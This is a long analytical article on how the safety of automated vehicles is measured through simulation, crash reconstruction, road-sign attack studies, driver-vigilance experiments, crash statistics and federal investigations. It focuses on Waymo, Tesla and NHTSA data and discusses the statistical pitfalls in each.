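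On a longer drive, the weight is the product of many such ratios, one for each step at which the other cars choose what to do. The hard part is choosing when a simulated driver should do something dangerous. Feng and colleagues trained a neural network to make this choice by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a reward. When they tried ordinary reinforcement learning on a related task, in which the network only had to cause crashes, it made no progress because so few moments had anything to do with a crash. They then discarded the 99.3% of moments that were harmless and trained the network on the rest. In the finished test, most of the simulated cars drive as recorded human drivers do, and only selected cars do something dangerous, at selected moments.

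In one experiment, the tested software drove 400 metres per run along a simulated two-lane highway. It crashed in about 1.6 of every ten million runs in ordinary traffic and about 32,000 of every ten million in the dangerous version, so each crash in the dangerous version was weighted, on average, as about 1/20,000 of an ordinary one. With this weighting, the two methods gave the same crash rate, types of crash and impact speeds, within the precision of the experiment. Estimating the crash rate to within about 30% took 190 million runs with ordinary simulation and about 91,000 with the accelerated method.

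The researchers also tested a real car running Autoware on two empty test tracks, where its software reacted to simulated vehicles around it. They reached the same precision after 156 runs at one track and 117 at the other, and estimated that ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million runs at each.

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the results agree on average with those from ordinary simulated traffic. The weights don't correct for differences between simulated traffic and a real road. If real drivers in the example above cut in dangerously twice as often as the tester believes, the estimated crash rate will be half the true one. An event that the simulated drivers never cause will not appear in the estimate. Feng and colleagues modelled other vehicles and the shape of the road, but left out conditions such as the weather. Mistakes in the training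 can also distort the estimate. One version of their method underestimated the crash rate, which they could see because they had also run the slow test.

Liu and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, put more work into making the traffic realistic. They gave each simulated driver a small chance of overlooking a nearby vehicle for a while, and adjusted the chances of different human errors until the mix of simulated crashes resembled the mix in real crash records. The simulation produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. This close match is less impressive than it looks because they had tuned the simulator towards it. The tuning also makes this laboratory method depend on observational data from crash records.

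In this traffic, Liu and colleagues estimated that Autoware would crash about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. They told the software exactly where every other vehicle was, so the estimate leaves out any crashes caused by misreading cameras and other sensors. It also doesn't measure Waymo's or Tesla's crash rate, because Autoware is a research platform and the researchers acknowledge that it may not match commercial systems.

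The simulation was more useful for finding faults. At one small roundabout, Autoware tried to steer round a car that was edging in and got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in particular relative positions, so a fixed list of scenarios would probably have missed it. The researchers reported the fault to Autoware's developers, who fixed it. In other runs, Autoware kept going when it had right of way, even though another car was plainly not going to stop. It also halted in the middle of a junction to let through a car that was facing a red light, because its predictions ignored traffic lights. Autoware's manual already listed this last problem, but nobody had known about the roundabout fault. Testers can therefore discover some unforeseen failures before release, which counts against the strong claim that only use will reveal them.

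A failure found in simulation matters more if real drivers would behave like the simulated ones. They often don't, according to *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026), which compares recorded crashes with crashes generated by several computer programs. Real drivers increasingly brake as a collision approaches, but in two of the programs the other vehicle mostly accelerates. A car that fails in such a simulation may have failed in a situation it would never meet on a real road. The researchers who made the comparison also developed a competing program, which did better on this measure.

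### Replaying fatal crashes

Researchers can also make simulated danger realistic by copying it from police files. In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo asked what would have happened if the company's software had been driving in fatal crashes that involved human drivers. They found 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, part of Waymo's service area, and could use 72 of them. The rest lacked records, involved unsuitable vehicles or took place on roads outside the study's limits, such as those with a speed limit above 45 mph.

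An outside engineering firm reconstructed the vehicles' movements without knowing that the client was Waymo or what the results were for. Scanlon and colleagues then ran simulations in which the software replaced one driver at a time. It replaced the driver who made the first unexpected move in 52 simulations and the driver who had to respond in 39.

If the original driver had been speeding, a simulated car that kept to the limit would reach the junction later and miss the other car by luck. The researchers therefore adjusted the simulated car's starting point so that the two vehicles would collide if neither reacted. The other vehicle took no evasive action, even if its driver had tried to in real life. They ran each simulation five times and kept the worst result.

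The software avoided all 52 crashes when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash. Many of those drivers had run a red light, turned across traffic without a large enough gap or drifted out of their lane. This result therefore mostly confirms that the software obeys signals, waits for gaps and stays in its lane. When it replaced the responding driver, it avoided 32 of 39 crashes and made four less severe. The other three, in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, were unchanged.

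In *Replaying real life* (2021), Waymo told the public that its software had avoided or mitigated 100% of the crashes in which its car wasn't struck from behind. That is accurate, but "mitigated" covers a wide range of outcomes. In one of the four mitigated crashes, the estimated risk of serious injury fell from 11% to 0.7%, but in another it fell only from 48% to 37%.

The sample also favours the software because it includes only fatal crashes, in which the human drivers were bound to do badly. It leaves out the times when a person avoided a crash that the software might not have, and any crashes that only software would cause. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that crashes between human drivers may not represent those a widely deployed self-driving system would have, and they say the results are not a full estimate of its effect on safety.

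*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compared the software with a harder benchmark, a computer model of a sober driver who, unlike any real person, is always looking at the danger. In 16 emergencies from the same area, the software prevented 12 crashes and the model 10. The software removed 93% of the risk of serious injury and the model 84%.

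A difference of two crashes is small, though the software also had the lower injury risk in every case. The comparison covers only the emergency response. According to a summary on Waymo's website, *Collision avoidance effectiveness*, the model driver approaches each conflict just as the software does, and the study excludes crashes in which the car is struck from behind. The 16 cases seem to be a subset of the 2021 ones, because the total matches the 12 crashes that the software needed an emergency manoeuvre to avoid in that study plus the four it made less severe. If so, the second study adds a better comparison but few or no new crashes.

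Outsiders couldn't repeat either study without Waymo's software, but they could ask for the same crash files, which Scanlon and colleagues got through public records requests.

Waymo uses more than old crashes to test its software. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a set of more than 13,000 scenarios for San Francisco and Phoenix. To check that the set was broad enough, Waymo simulated collisions that might have happened on the road if test drivers had not taken control. A change meant to be cautious had mixed effects in the tests. One software release slowed down where the previous version would have passed, and it had more simulated collisions. Waymo kept the change because the software still met its acceptance criteria.

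*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how Waymo runs predefined scenarios and then simulates large-scale service to measure overall performance. Scanlon and colleagues cite it for the view that no single method is enough to judge safety.

*Mutual Benefit* (Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues, 2024) makes the stronger claim that cars have to be tested on public streets. It describes how one of the Google cars that preceded Waymo met a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck with a broom, and argues that no plausible simulation could have included that. Nobody would have thought of that scene in advance, but a car with cameras and a human driver could also have recorded it, and engineers could then have added it to a simulator. The example shows that researchers need to observe real streets, but not that an unproven car has to be driving itself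 at the time, unless they want to know how people behave around a car with no driver.

### Altered road signs

Simulators that supply the position of every vehicle can't test whether the car detects and identifies objects correctly. Security researchers test this by altering what is in front of the cameras. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a stop sign and ran images of it through an image classifier, a program that assigns pictures to categories. The classifier labeled it a speed limit sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames taken from a moving car.

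The researchers had trained that classifier themselves and knew how it worked inside. It only labelled pictures of signs, whereas a car also has to find the sign, follow it as it gets closer and decide what to do. The experiment showed a weakness in a type of program that cars use, but not whether the same trick would work on a car that people can buy.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested published attacks against the sign-recognition systems of commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but most of that success didn't carry over to other systems. The overall success rate was much lower than earlier research had suggested.

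One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory after detecting it. If the car recognises a stop sign even briefly, it may keep treating the sign as present until it has driven past. An attacker who wants to hide a sign then has to prevent detection throughout the approach. Memory makes fake signs more effective, because the system may retain a sign it detected for only a moment. Laboratory studies usually measure the success rate per video frame, which can therefore overstate how well hiding a sign works and understate how well a fake sign works.

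To discover this, the researchers had to test cars of the kind the public drives, but they didn't need to test them in traffic and could choose the signs and conditions themselves. Such experiments can't show how often anyone tampers with signs on public roads. Finding that out requires observation.

### The person behind the wheel

With driver assistance, a software mistake becomes dangerous if the driver fails to catch it. Psychologists have long known that people get worse at watching for rare events as time passes, and a simulator lets them measure the decline without putting anyone at risk. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) had people watch for hazards during a 40-minute drive in a simulated automated car. The participants detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly as the drive went on.

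This design's strength is that the experimenters know about every hazard, including those the driver misses. But the participants know they can't be hurt, meet hazards far more often than a driver normally would, and take part in only one session. Someone who drives the same assisted car to work for months may learn to watch it better or come to trust it too much.

For the Advanced Vehicle Technology study, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) fitted cameras and recorders to cars that people used every day. *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (Fridman et al., 2019) analysed 21 Tesla owners who had driven about 323,000 miles, roughly a third of that distance with Autopilot on. It examined nearly 19,000 occasions when Autopilot was switched off, many of them in tricky situations, and concluded that the drivers had generally stayed alert enough to take over when necessary.

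The two studies counted different things, which may explain why this finding seems to contradict the simulator result. The simulator experimenters had placed the hazards themselves, so they could count the ones drivers missed. Fridman and colleagues started from moments when the driver took control, so their data could easily omit a hazard that the driver never noticed and that did no harm. The owners had also volunteered and chose when to use Autopilot, perhaps mainly on easy roads.

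Other work from the MIT project is closer to the simulator's findings. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021) examined 290 occasions when drivers took over from Autopilot. The drivers looked away from the road more while Autopilot was on than after they took control. Looking away makes drivers more likely to miss a hazard, though they don't always miss one.

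*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) reports a study by MIT and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund. The researchers lent cars to 20 volunteers for a month. Ten drove a Range Rover with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, and ten drove a Volvo that could also keep itself in the centre of its lane. The researchers filmed the drivers and looked for signs of inattention, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel.

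Drivers using the Volvo's lane-centring system showed little difference at first, but by the end of the month they were more than twice as likely to show signs of inattention as at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving without assistance. These multiples are rough because the study had only ten people per car, and a different make of car might produce different ones.

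The simulator study and the field trial both found that supervision gets worse with time, but over different timescales. A 40-minute experiment can show fatigue within a drive but not a habit that takes weeks to form, so a tester who studies only people new to the system could easily miss the habit. The month-long trial could detect it because the same drivers were followed as they got used to the car. But the trial couldn't measure how many crashes the habit causes, because 20 people will have hardly any crashes in a month. Estimating that requires records from far more drivers, and the researcher doesn't control their reasons for switching the system on.

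## Crash statistics and complaints from cars on the road

The number of cars a researcher has to follow to estimate a crash rate depends on how rare the crashes are.

### How many miles a rare harm requires

Suppose a type of car causes deaths at an average rate of r per mile. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is (1 − r)^n, which for a very small r is almost exactly e^(−rn). A tester whose fleet has driven n miles without a death can work backwards from this. If a car with death rate r would have had only a 5% chance of such a clean record, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower than r. The distance needed is

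n = −ln(1 − C) / r

where C is the confidence required. At 95% confidence the top of the fraction is almost exactly 3, so the fleet has to drive far enough for a car with death rate r to have caused three deaths on average.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, used the American death rate for 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. The formula then gives about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock made the same calculation for reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) and reported crashes (190), and asked two harder questions as well:

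| What the tester wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Injuries | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, given a record with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A car that is 20% safer than human drivers really is safer (with an 80% chance of succeeding) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

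The figures in the last row are much larger than those in the first because the tester has to detect a small difference between two numbers, one of which varies by chance. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and a car 20% safer would cause about 43, a difference of 11. But the safer car's count has a standard deviation of about 6.6, the square root of 43. A test at 95% confidence requires a gap of 1.645 standard deviations, which is also about 11. The safer car would therefore pass only if it caused no more deaths than expected, which would happen about half the time. Raising the chance of passing to 80% would take 11 billion miles, or 215 billion if the car were only 5% safer.

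*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates assume a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from a different formula. It also has little effect on the example above, where the expected number of deaths exceeds Kalra and Paddock's minimum of 30. It does matter for a much safer car, such as one with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers. For that car, the RAND formula gives about 177 million miles, over which the car would cause 0.4 deaths on average. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare and independent events, gives about 578 million miles.

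Waymo's cars have driven 271.3 million driverless miles, close to the 275 million in the first row. That doesn't show that they cause fewer deaths, because the 275 million figure assumes a record with no deaths. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. The distance needed rises to 435 million miles if a fleet's record includes one death, and to 578 million if it includes two. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to test for a difference in deaths, and it doesn't report them as a separate category.

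Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone couldn't prove a car safe before release. For death rates, this is good evidence for the strong claim that some facts about harm are available only from use. Simulation can get round this only as far as its traffic resembles real traffic. The argument is weaker for injuries and crashes, because a pilot service can cover tens of millions of miles. The death rate used for comparison also changes. In America it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and was 1.20 in 2024, according to Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*.

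### Waymo compared with human drivers

The main peer-reviewed comparison of Waymo with human drivers is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo. It covers 56.7 million miles and sorts crashes into 11 types. Collisions between vehicles at intersections accounted for the largest reduction. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer of these collisions in which someone was injured than human drivers would have had over the same distance (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and 91% fewer in which an airbag deployed (76% to 98%).

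On its website, Waymo applies the same methods to newer data. The table below covers its driving through June 2026. Waymo publishes the percentages and the number of crashes avoided. The other figures are calculated from those, and the intervals don't account for uncertainty in the human rate.

| Crash outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
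| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Chance can't explain differences this large. The count of serious crashes is the smallest and the least certain, because Waymo doesn't classify a crash as serious until it has a police report. Two more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%, still a large reduction.

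The benefit varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, where human drivers would have had 93. They had 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, where human drivers would have had 169, and these made up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Some types are still too rare to judge. Waymo's cars had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, where human drivers would have had 13, and a difference of four could easily be luck. The benchmark covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven too little on freeways, and none of its main cities gets much snow.

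Not all the decisions involved in choosing a human benchmark favour Waymo. Police records miss an estimated 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes in which an airbag deploys and still finds an 82% reduction, so its overall finding doesn't depend on the adjustment.

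Waymo also weights the human rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Scanlon and colleagues cite a San Francisco study in which this raised the benchmark to more than 30% above the county's average. Early on, Waymo had kept to areas with fewer crashes. The benchmark doesn't account for time of day. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, a study on Waymo's website, found that human crash rates on surface streets peak between midnight and 4 am. The comparison therefore understates Waymo's advantage if its cars do a larger share of their driving at those hours than the average person does, and overstates it if they do a smaller share.

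The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo defends including them because it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are and because, it says, nobody knows how many miles impaired people drive. That is reasonable for Waymo's purpose, but someone who never drives drunk can't use the result to decide whether a Waymo would be safer than driving themselves. Waymo also can't compare itself with taxi drivers, because their crash and mileage data aren't public. A study with the insurer Swiss Re used a stricter benchmark, people driving recent models, which have better safety features. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than those drivers.

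Another difficulty is that an empty car has nobody inside to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a single-author preprint, compared the share of crashes that injured someone. It was 28% for driverless cars overall, 44% for those with someone aboard, and 66% for human drivers. By that estimate, empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as the reduction in injuries. That is a convincing argument that Waymo's cars crash less, but it doesn't show how much safer a passenger is. Measuring that would require crashes and miles from occupied trips only.

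Waymo also pools all its software versions, since splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes in each group. Its totals therefore average over past systems, weighted towards recent ones because the fleet has grown. A new release could be worse than the previous one for months before the difference showed up in the average.

### An outside check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), as a preprint in July 2026. It had been submitted to a journal but not yet peer reviewed. The researchers wanted to compare crashes that police would hear about, because American drivers usually have to report a crash only if it injures someone or causes more than about $1,000 of damage. But robotaxi companies had to report far smaller bumps, such as a car scraping its underside as it turned into a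 car park.

According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They counted an airbag deployment as reportable, but not a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene. They judged only 22% of the crashes reportable, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars with no driver.

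Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles in that time. Smart Cities Dive gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. With only 64 Waymo crashes, random variation means the true reduction could be from about 60% to 76%, even if every judgement about what to include was right. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven much less, its rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

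Sorting the incidents by whether police would have heard of them makes an enormous difference. Jang's count of driverless Waymo incidents in the federal files for the same years, before any such sorting, was 455. Over 50 million miles, that is about nine per million, more than twice the human rate. An analyst who skipped the sorting could conclude from the same files that Waymo's cars are twice as dangerous as people. Even the sorted comparison may be somewhat unfair to Waymo, because people don't report every crash that they should, while the companies have strong reasons to.

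The IIHS found an 81% reduction in crashes with injuries, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. The agreement is reassuring, although the IIHS had to use Waymo's mileage data. The IIHS figures also cover only crashes, so, as Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) points out, they leave out cars that block emergency vehicles, stop in cycle lanes or pass school buses.

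### Tesla's robotaxis in Austin

A crash rate is uncertain when both the crashes and the miles are few, as with Tesla's robotaxis. Tesla reported nine crashes in Austin from the service's launch in June 2025 to that November, by which time the cars had driven about 500,000 miles with an employee on board to supervise. Journalists had to estimate the mileage from a chart that Tesla gave investors.

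Nine crashes in half a million miles is 18 per million miles. The exact 95% Poisson interval for a count of nine is 4.1 to 17.1 crashes, so the underlying rate could be anywhere from about eight to 34 per million miles. Tesla's robotaxis appear to crash more than four times as often as human drivers, whose rate the IIHS puts at 4.06 per million miles, and even the low end of the interval is about twice the human rate.

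But this comparison includes every crash Tesla had to report and only the human crashes that were reported to police. If 22% of Tesla's crashes were serious enough for a police report, as in the IIHS sample, only two of the nine would count. Two crashes in 500,000 miles would be four per million miles, the same as the human rate, with an interval from 0.5 to 14, or from one-eighth of the human rate to more than three times it.

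The 22% may not apply to Tesla. In June 2025 the regulator stopped requiring companies to report the most minor damage, so the crashes they still had to report were probably more serious on average. If all nine crashes would have been reported to the police, the first comparison would be right. Someone could settle this by reading the crash descriptions, as the IIHS did for other companies, but Tesla had its descriptions redacted from the public files as confidential business information.

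Comparing Tesla with Waymo avoids part of the problem, since both companies report under the same order. Waymo's rate of nine incidents per million miles is half of Tesla's 18, but it lies within Tesla's interval, so Tesla's nine crashes were too few to show a difference. By mid-January 2026, Tesla's count had reached 14 over roughly 800,000 miles. Its rate had barely changed, at 17.5 per million, but the interval had narrowed to between 9.6 and 29, which excludes Waymo's rate. This is weak evidence that Tesla's cars had more incidents per mile than Waymo's. It would be stronger if Tesla had published its mileage and if the reporting rules hadn't changed between the two periods.

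Tesla's employees could also intervene, so these figures measure the software and a supervisor together. The nearly 2 million miles that Tesla had driven without a supervisor by the end of September 2026 will be more informative about the software. Researchers who use that mileage have to count only the crashes that occurred without a supervisor, because dividing all of Tesla's crashes by its unsupervised miles would give a meaningless rate.

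### The federal crash-reporting order

Most of these counts come from NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order, which requires companies to report crashes. NHTSA designed it mainly to find defects and enforce recalls, but researchers have since had to use it for a purpose it doesn't suit.

The order sets different thresholds for the two kinds of system. For automated driving systems, companies originally had to report any crash on a public road that caused property damage, however slight. For driver assistance, they had to report only crashes with more serious consequences, such as a death, a trip to hospital or an airbag deployment, and only if the system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. The 30-second rule prevents a company from leaving out a crash because the software switched itself off just before the car hit something. It also means that the system may not have been steering when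 a reported crash happened.

Because the thresholds differ, nobody can use the raw files to compare Tesla's driver assistance with Waymo's robotaxis. Comparisons over time are also difficult. The June 2025 amendment raised the damage threshold for automated driving systems to $1,000 and ended the reporting of driver-assistance crashes whose only listed consequence was a tow, so a fall in reported crashes after that date may reflect the new rules. The amendment also removed the crash postcode from the form. NHTSA restored the postcode field in September, but Waymo's downloadable data have a gap for the months in between.

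The files also need a lot of cleaning. Jang started with 3,773 reports about automated driving systems. Some were updated versions of earlier reports, and sometimes two companies had reported the same crash, as Cruise and its owner General Motors did. Jang removed these duplicates, along with crashes in car parks and crashes where the system was off, which left 2,668 incidents. After further checking the descriptions, Jang kept 2,450.

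Even simple fields can mislead. When a car has no driver, Waymo writes "None" in the field for the type of driver, whereas Cruise always wrote that the operator was remote. A researcher who searches for "None" in the records from 2021 to 2024 will find 455 Waymo incidents and just one from any other company. Towing is an unreliable sign of a serious crash because companies also tow barely damaged cars that can't drive themselves back. In Jang's data, the automated car was the only vehicle towed in 791 crashes, whereas the other vehicle was towed in just 159. If any tow counts as serious, crashes while reversing seem to make up ten times as large a share of serious robotaxi crashes as of serious human ones. If only a tow of the other vehicle counts, the robotaxi record contains no serious crashes while reversing.

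The companies write the crash descriptions themselves. Jang used a language model to classify them and then checked the results against the damage recorded elsewhere in the form. The damage showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of these from the text. Jang attributes the errors to the way companies frame events. In almost 18% of crashes with an airbag deployment, the description didn't mention the airbag and the model classified the crash as one police wouldn't have heard about. Teoh and colleagues also relied on these descriptions but read them by hand, which they call unsustainable as fleets grow.

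The most serious gap is that the order doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drove, or whether a human driver was on board for those miles. The IIHS found 50 crashes that police would probably have heard about involving Cruise and ten involving Zoox, another robotaxi company, but it couldn't calculate a crash rate for either. Scanlon and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that, as far as they knew, only Waymo had released mileage in a form that researchers could combine with the crash reports. They work for Waymo and have an interest in saying this, but the IIHS reached the same conclusion.

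Researchers can still study the mix of crash types without mileage data. Jang found that the share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a smaller share. The mix shows which types of crash a system is relatively good at avoiding, but a fleet with the same mix could crash ten times as often.

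Jang also tried to approximate a crash rate by using the number of times a car is hit from behind as a substitute for mileage. This assumes that cars are hit from behind in proportion to how far they drive. The number of times a car rear-ends others, divided by the number of times others rear-end it, is 1 for human drivers and was 0.12 for driverless cars. Scanlon and colleagues doubt that such methods suit automated driving systems, because software that controls all of the driving also affects how often other people run into the car. The IIHS results support them, since Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40% less often per mile than human drivers. Correcting the ratio for that gives 0.07, or 93% fewer rear-end crashes caused per mile, close to the 91% that the IIHS calculated from mileage. Jang's method was therefore fairly accurate here, but confirming that required mileage data.

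### The Autosteer claim

NHTSA made a serious error because it lacked mileage data. In January 2017, when it closed its investigation of the fatal 2016 Autopilot crash, it reported that Tesla's rate of crashes with an airbag deployment had fallen by almost 40%, from 1.3 to 0.8 per million miles, after the company installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane. Tesla repeatedly cited the figure as official evidence that Autopilot saved lives.

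NHTSA didn't publish the data from Tesla that it had used. Quality Control Systems, a small statistics firm, sued for the data under freedom of information law and published its analysis in 2019. For most of the cars, the records lacked some of the mileage from before Autosteer was installed. NHTSA's crash rate calculation had in effect counted those missing miles as zero, while still including crashes from that period.

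Missing mileage records can distort crash rates. Suppose a group of cars has ten crashes in ten million miles before an update and the same after it, or one crash per million miles both times. If the company has lost the records of four million of the earlier miles, the earlier rate appears to be ten crashes in six million miles, or 1.67 per million. The update then seems to have cut the crash rate by 40%, although the true rate didn't change.

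Only 5,714 of the 43,781 cars had complete mileage records. Among those, the crash rate rose by 59% after Autosteer was installed, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. This doesn't show that Autosteer caused more crashes, because cars with complete records may differ from the rest, as Tesla pointed out, and the comparison covered all driving after the installation, whether or not Autosteer was on. NHTSA later said it had not assessed how effective Autosteer was. The firm's analysis shows that the data couldn't support the claim that Autosteer made driving safer, which outsiders discovered only after two years and a lawsuit.

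### What the company never receives

A company's logs have gaps too. When NHTSA closed a later and much larger investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, it explained in its closing report why it couldn't establish how often cars crashed with Autopilot on. Tesla learns of crashes through telematics, the data its cars send over the mobile network. If a car has no signal or the impact damages its antenna, Tesla may not learn of even a severe crash.

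Tesla also received data mainly from crashes that set off an airbag or another explosive safety device, such as a seat-belt tensioner. According to NHTSA, airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes reported to American police. If assisted cars crashed as often as other cars, comparing only the airbag crashes of assisted cars with all police-reported crashes of other cars would make the assisted cars seem more than five times safer.

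Even full access to Tesla's logs would not give a complete count of crashes, because the records of some crashes never reached the company. Police and hospital records can fill in some of the missing crashes, but they rarely show whether the driving software was on. To count the crashes properly, a researcher needs Tesla's logs, the police and hospital records, and a way to match them.

### California's disengagement counts

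Disengagement reports seem to solve the problem that crashes are rare. California's test drivers took control far more often than they crashed, so even a small fleet produced plenty of data. Journalists ranked companies by miles per disengagement.

The state requires companies to report a disengagement when the technology fails or when safety requires the driver to take over, but each company decides which disengagements qualify. In its figures for 2017 and 2018, Apple at first reported every disengagement, a total of 76,557 over about 24,600 miles, or roughly three per mile. In July 2018 it began to report only those it considered important, and recorded 28 over the next 56,135 miles, or about one every 2,000 miles. Apple may also have improved its software over that time, but the change in reporting makes it impossible to tell from these figures.

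Companies also choose where to test, and a car in a quiet suburb will have fewer disengagements than one running the same software in San Francisco at rush hour. Ranking companies by disengagements can do harm, because it gives them a reason to avoid difficult streets and to discourage test drivers from taking over when in doubt. The measure stops working once the public begins to ride in driverless robotaxis, which have no driver to take over.

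Disengagements are more useful inside a company, where an engineer can replay one in a simulator to find out whether the car would have crashed if the driver hadn't taken over, as Waymo does. An outsider who has only the count can't tell which disengagements were near misses and which were just precautions by the driver.

### Phantom braking

Some failures cause no crash, so they never appear in crash reports. One example is phantom braking, in which a car brakes suddenly when nothing is in its way. It frightens the people in the car and could cause a crash if another vehicle is close behind.

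Tesla owners alerted NHTSA to unexpected braking in their cars. In May 2021 Tesla began removing radar from its Model 3 and Model Y cars in North America and relying on cameras. Complaints to NHTSA about the braking rose sharply later that year. In February 2022, after receiving 354 complaints in nine months, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 416,000 cars. The owners who complained had reported no crashes or injuries. By May 2022 the number of complaints had risen to 758.

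These counts don't give a failure rate. The first total is about one complaint for every 1,200 cars, but most drivers never write to a regulator, and one driver may have experienced the fault dozens of times. The Washington Post also reported on the problem two weeks before the investigation opened, so some of the later increase may have come from owners who had just learned that they could complain. The timing doesn't prove that removing the radar was responsible, because Tesla was also changing its software over the same months. An engineer could test whether it was by driving the same route in cars with and without radar.

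Complaints can still reveal a problem that no official record would have captured. Hundreds of Tesla owners found that their cars sometimes braked for no reason. They needed no logs, software access or help from Tesla, because they could feel the car brake and see that the road was empty. A track test in which a dummy child steps out would not have revealed the fault, since the correct response there is to brake. A tester would have to drive long distances on open roads and watch for unnecessary braking, which someone who already suspected the fault could do before release.

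## Investigations of single crashes and failures

Complaints from Tesla owners revealed phantom braking but not its cause. Investigators usually explain a failure by reconstructing a single event from wreckage, recordings, interviews and company documents.

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and NHTSA do much of this work. The NTSB determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends ways to prevent others like it, but it can't order a recall or punish anyone. It admits the organisations involved as "parties" to the investigation, which helps it get data that only they hold. According to Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the board usually releases initial facts within 30 days and a final report after 12 to 24 months. It may also release evidence before it reaches a conclusion. Fortune (2019) reported that the board published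 more than 400 pages on the fatal Uber crash two weeks before it was due to name a cause. NHTSA, which can order recalls, often investigates the same event.

### A truck across the road

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown was using Autopilot in his Tesla Model S near Williston, Florida, when an oncoming truck turned left across his side of the highway. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and Brown died. The wreckage showed how the collision happened, but not why neither the car nor Brown had braked. According to Good Morning America, the truck driver refused to be interviewed, so investigators never learned whether he had seen the Tesla.

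Much of the other information about the crash came from the car's data. *Investigation PE 16-007*, Habib's report for NHTSA, states that Autopilot was on, that the automatic emergency braking gave no warning and didn't brake, and that Brown did nothing to avoid the truck. He had set the speed at 74 mph. The car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on, according to EHS Today (2017), but the sensor measured force on the wheel and could have missed a light grip.

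The NTSB learned of the crash only when NHTSA began its own investigation, more than seven weeks later. It determined that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with Brown's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It also found that Tesla's design had permitted this overreliance. ISHN's *Driver errors, overreliance on automation, led to fatal Tesla crash* reports that the car let a driver disengage for long periods and use Autopilot in ways that Tesla's own guidance warned against. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said Tesla had allowed Brown to use the system outside the environment it was designed for.

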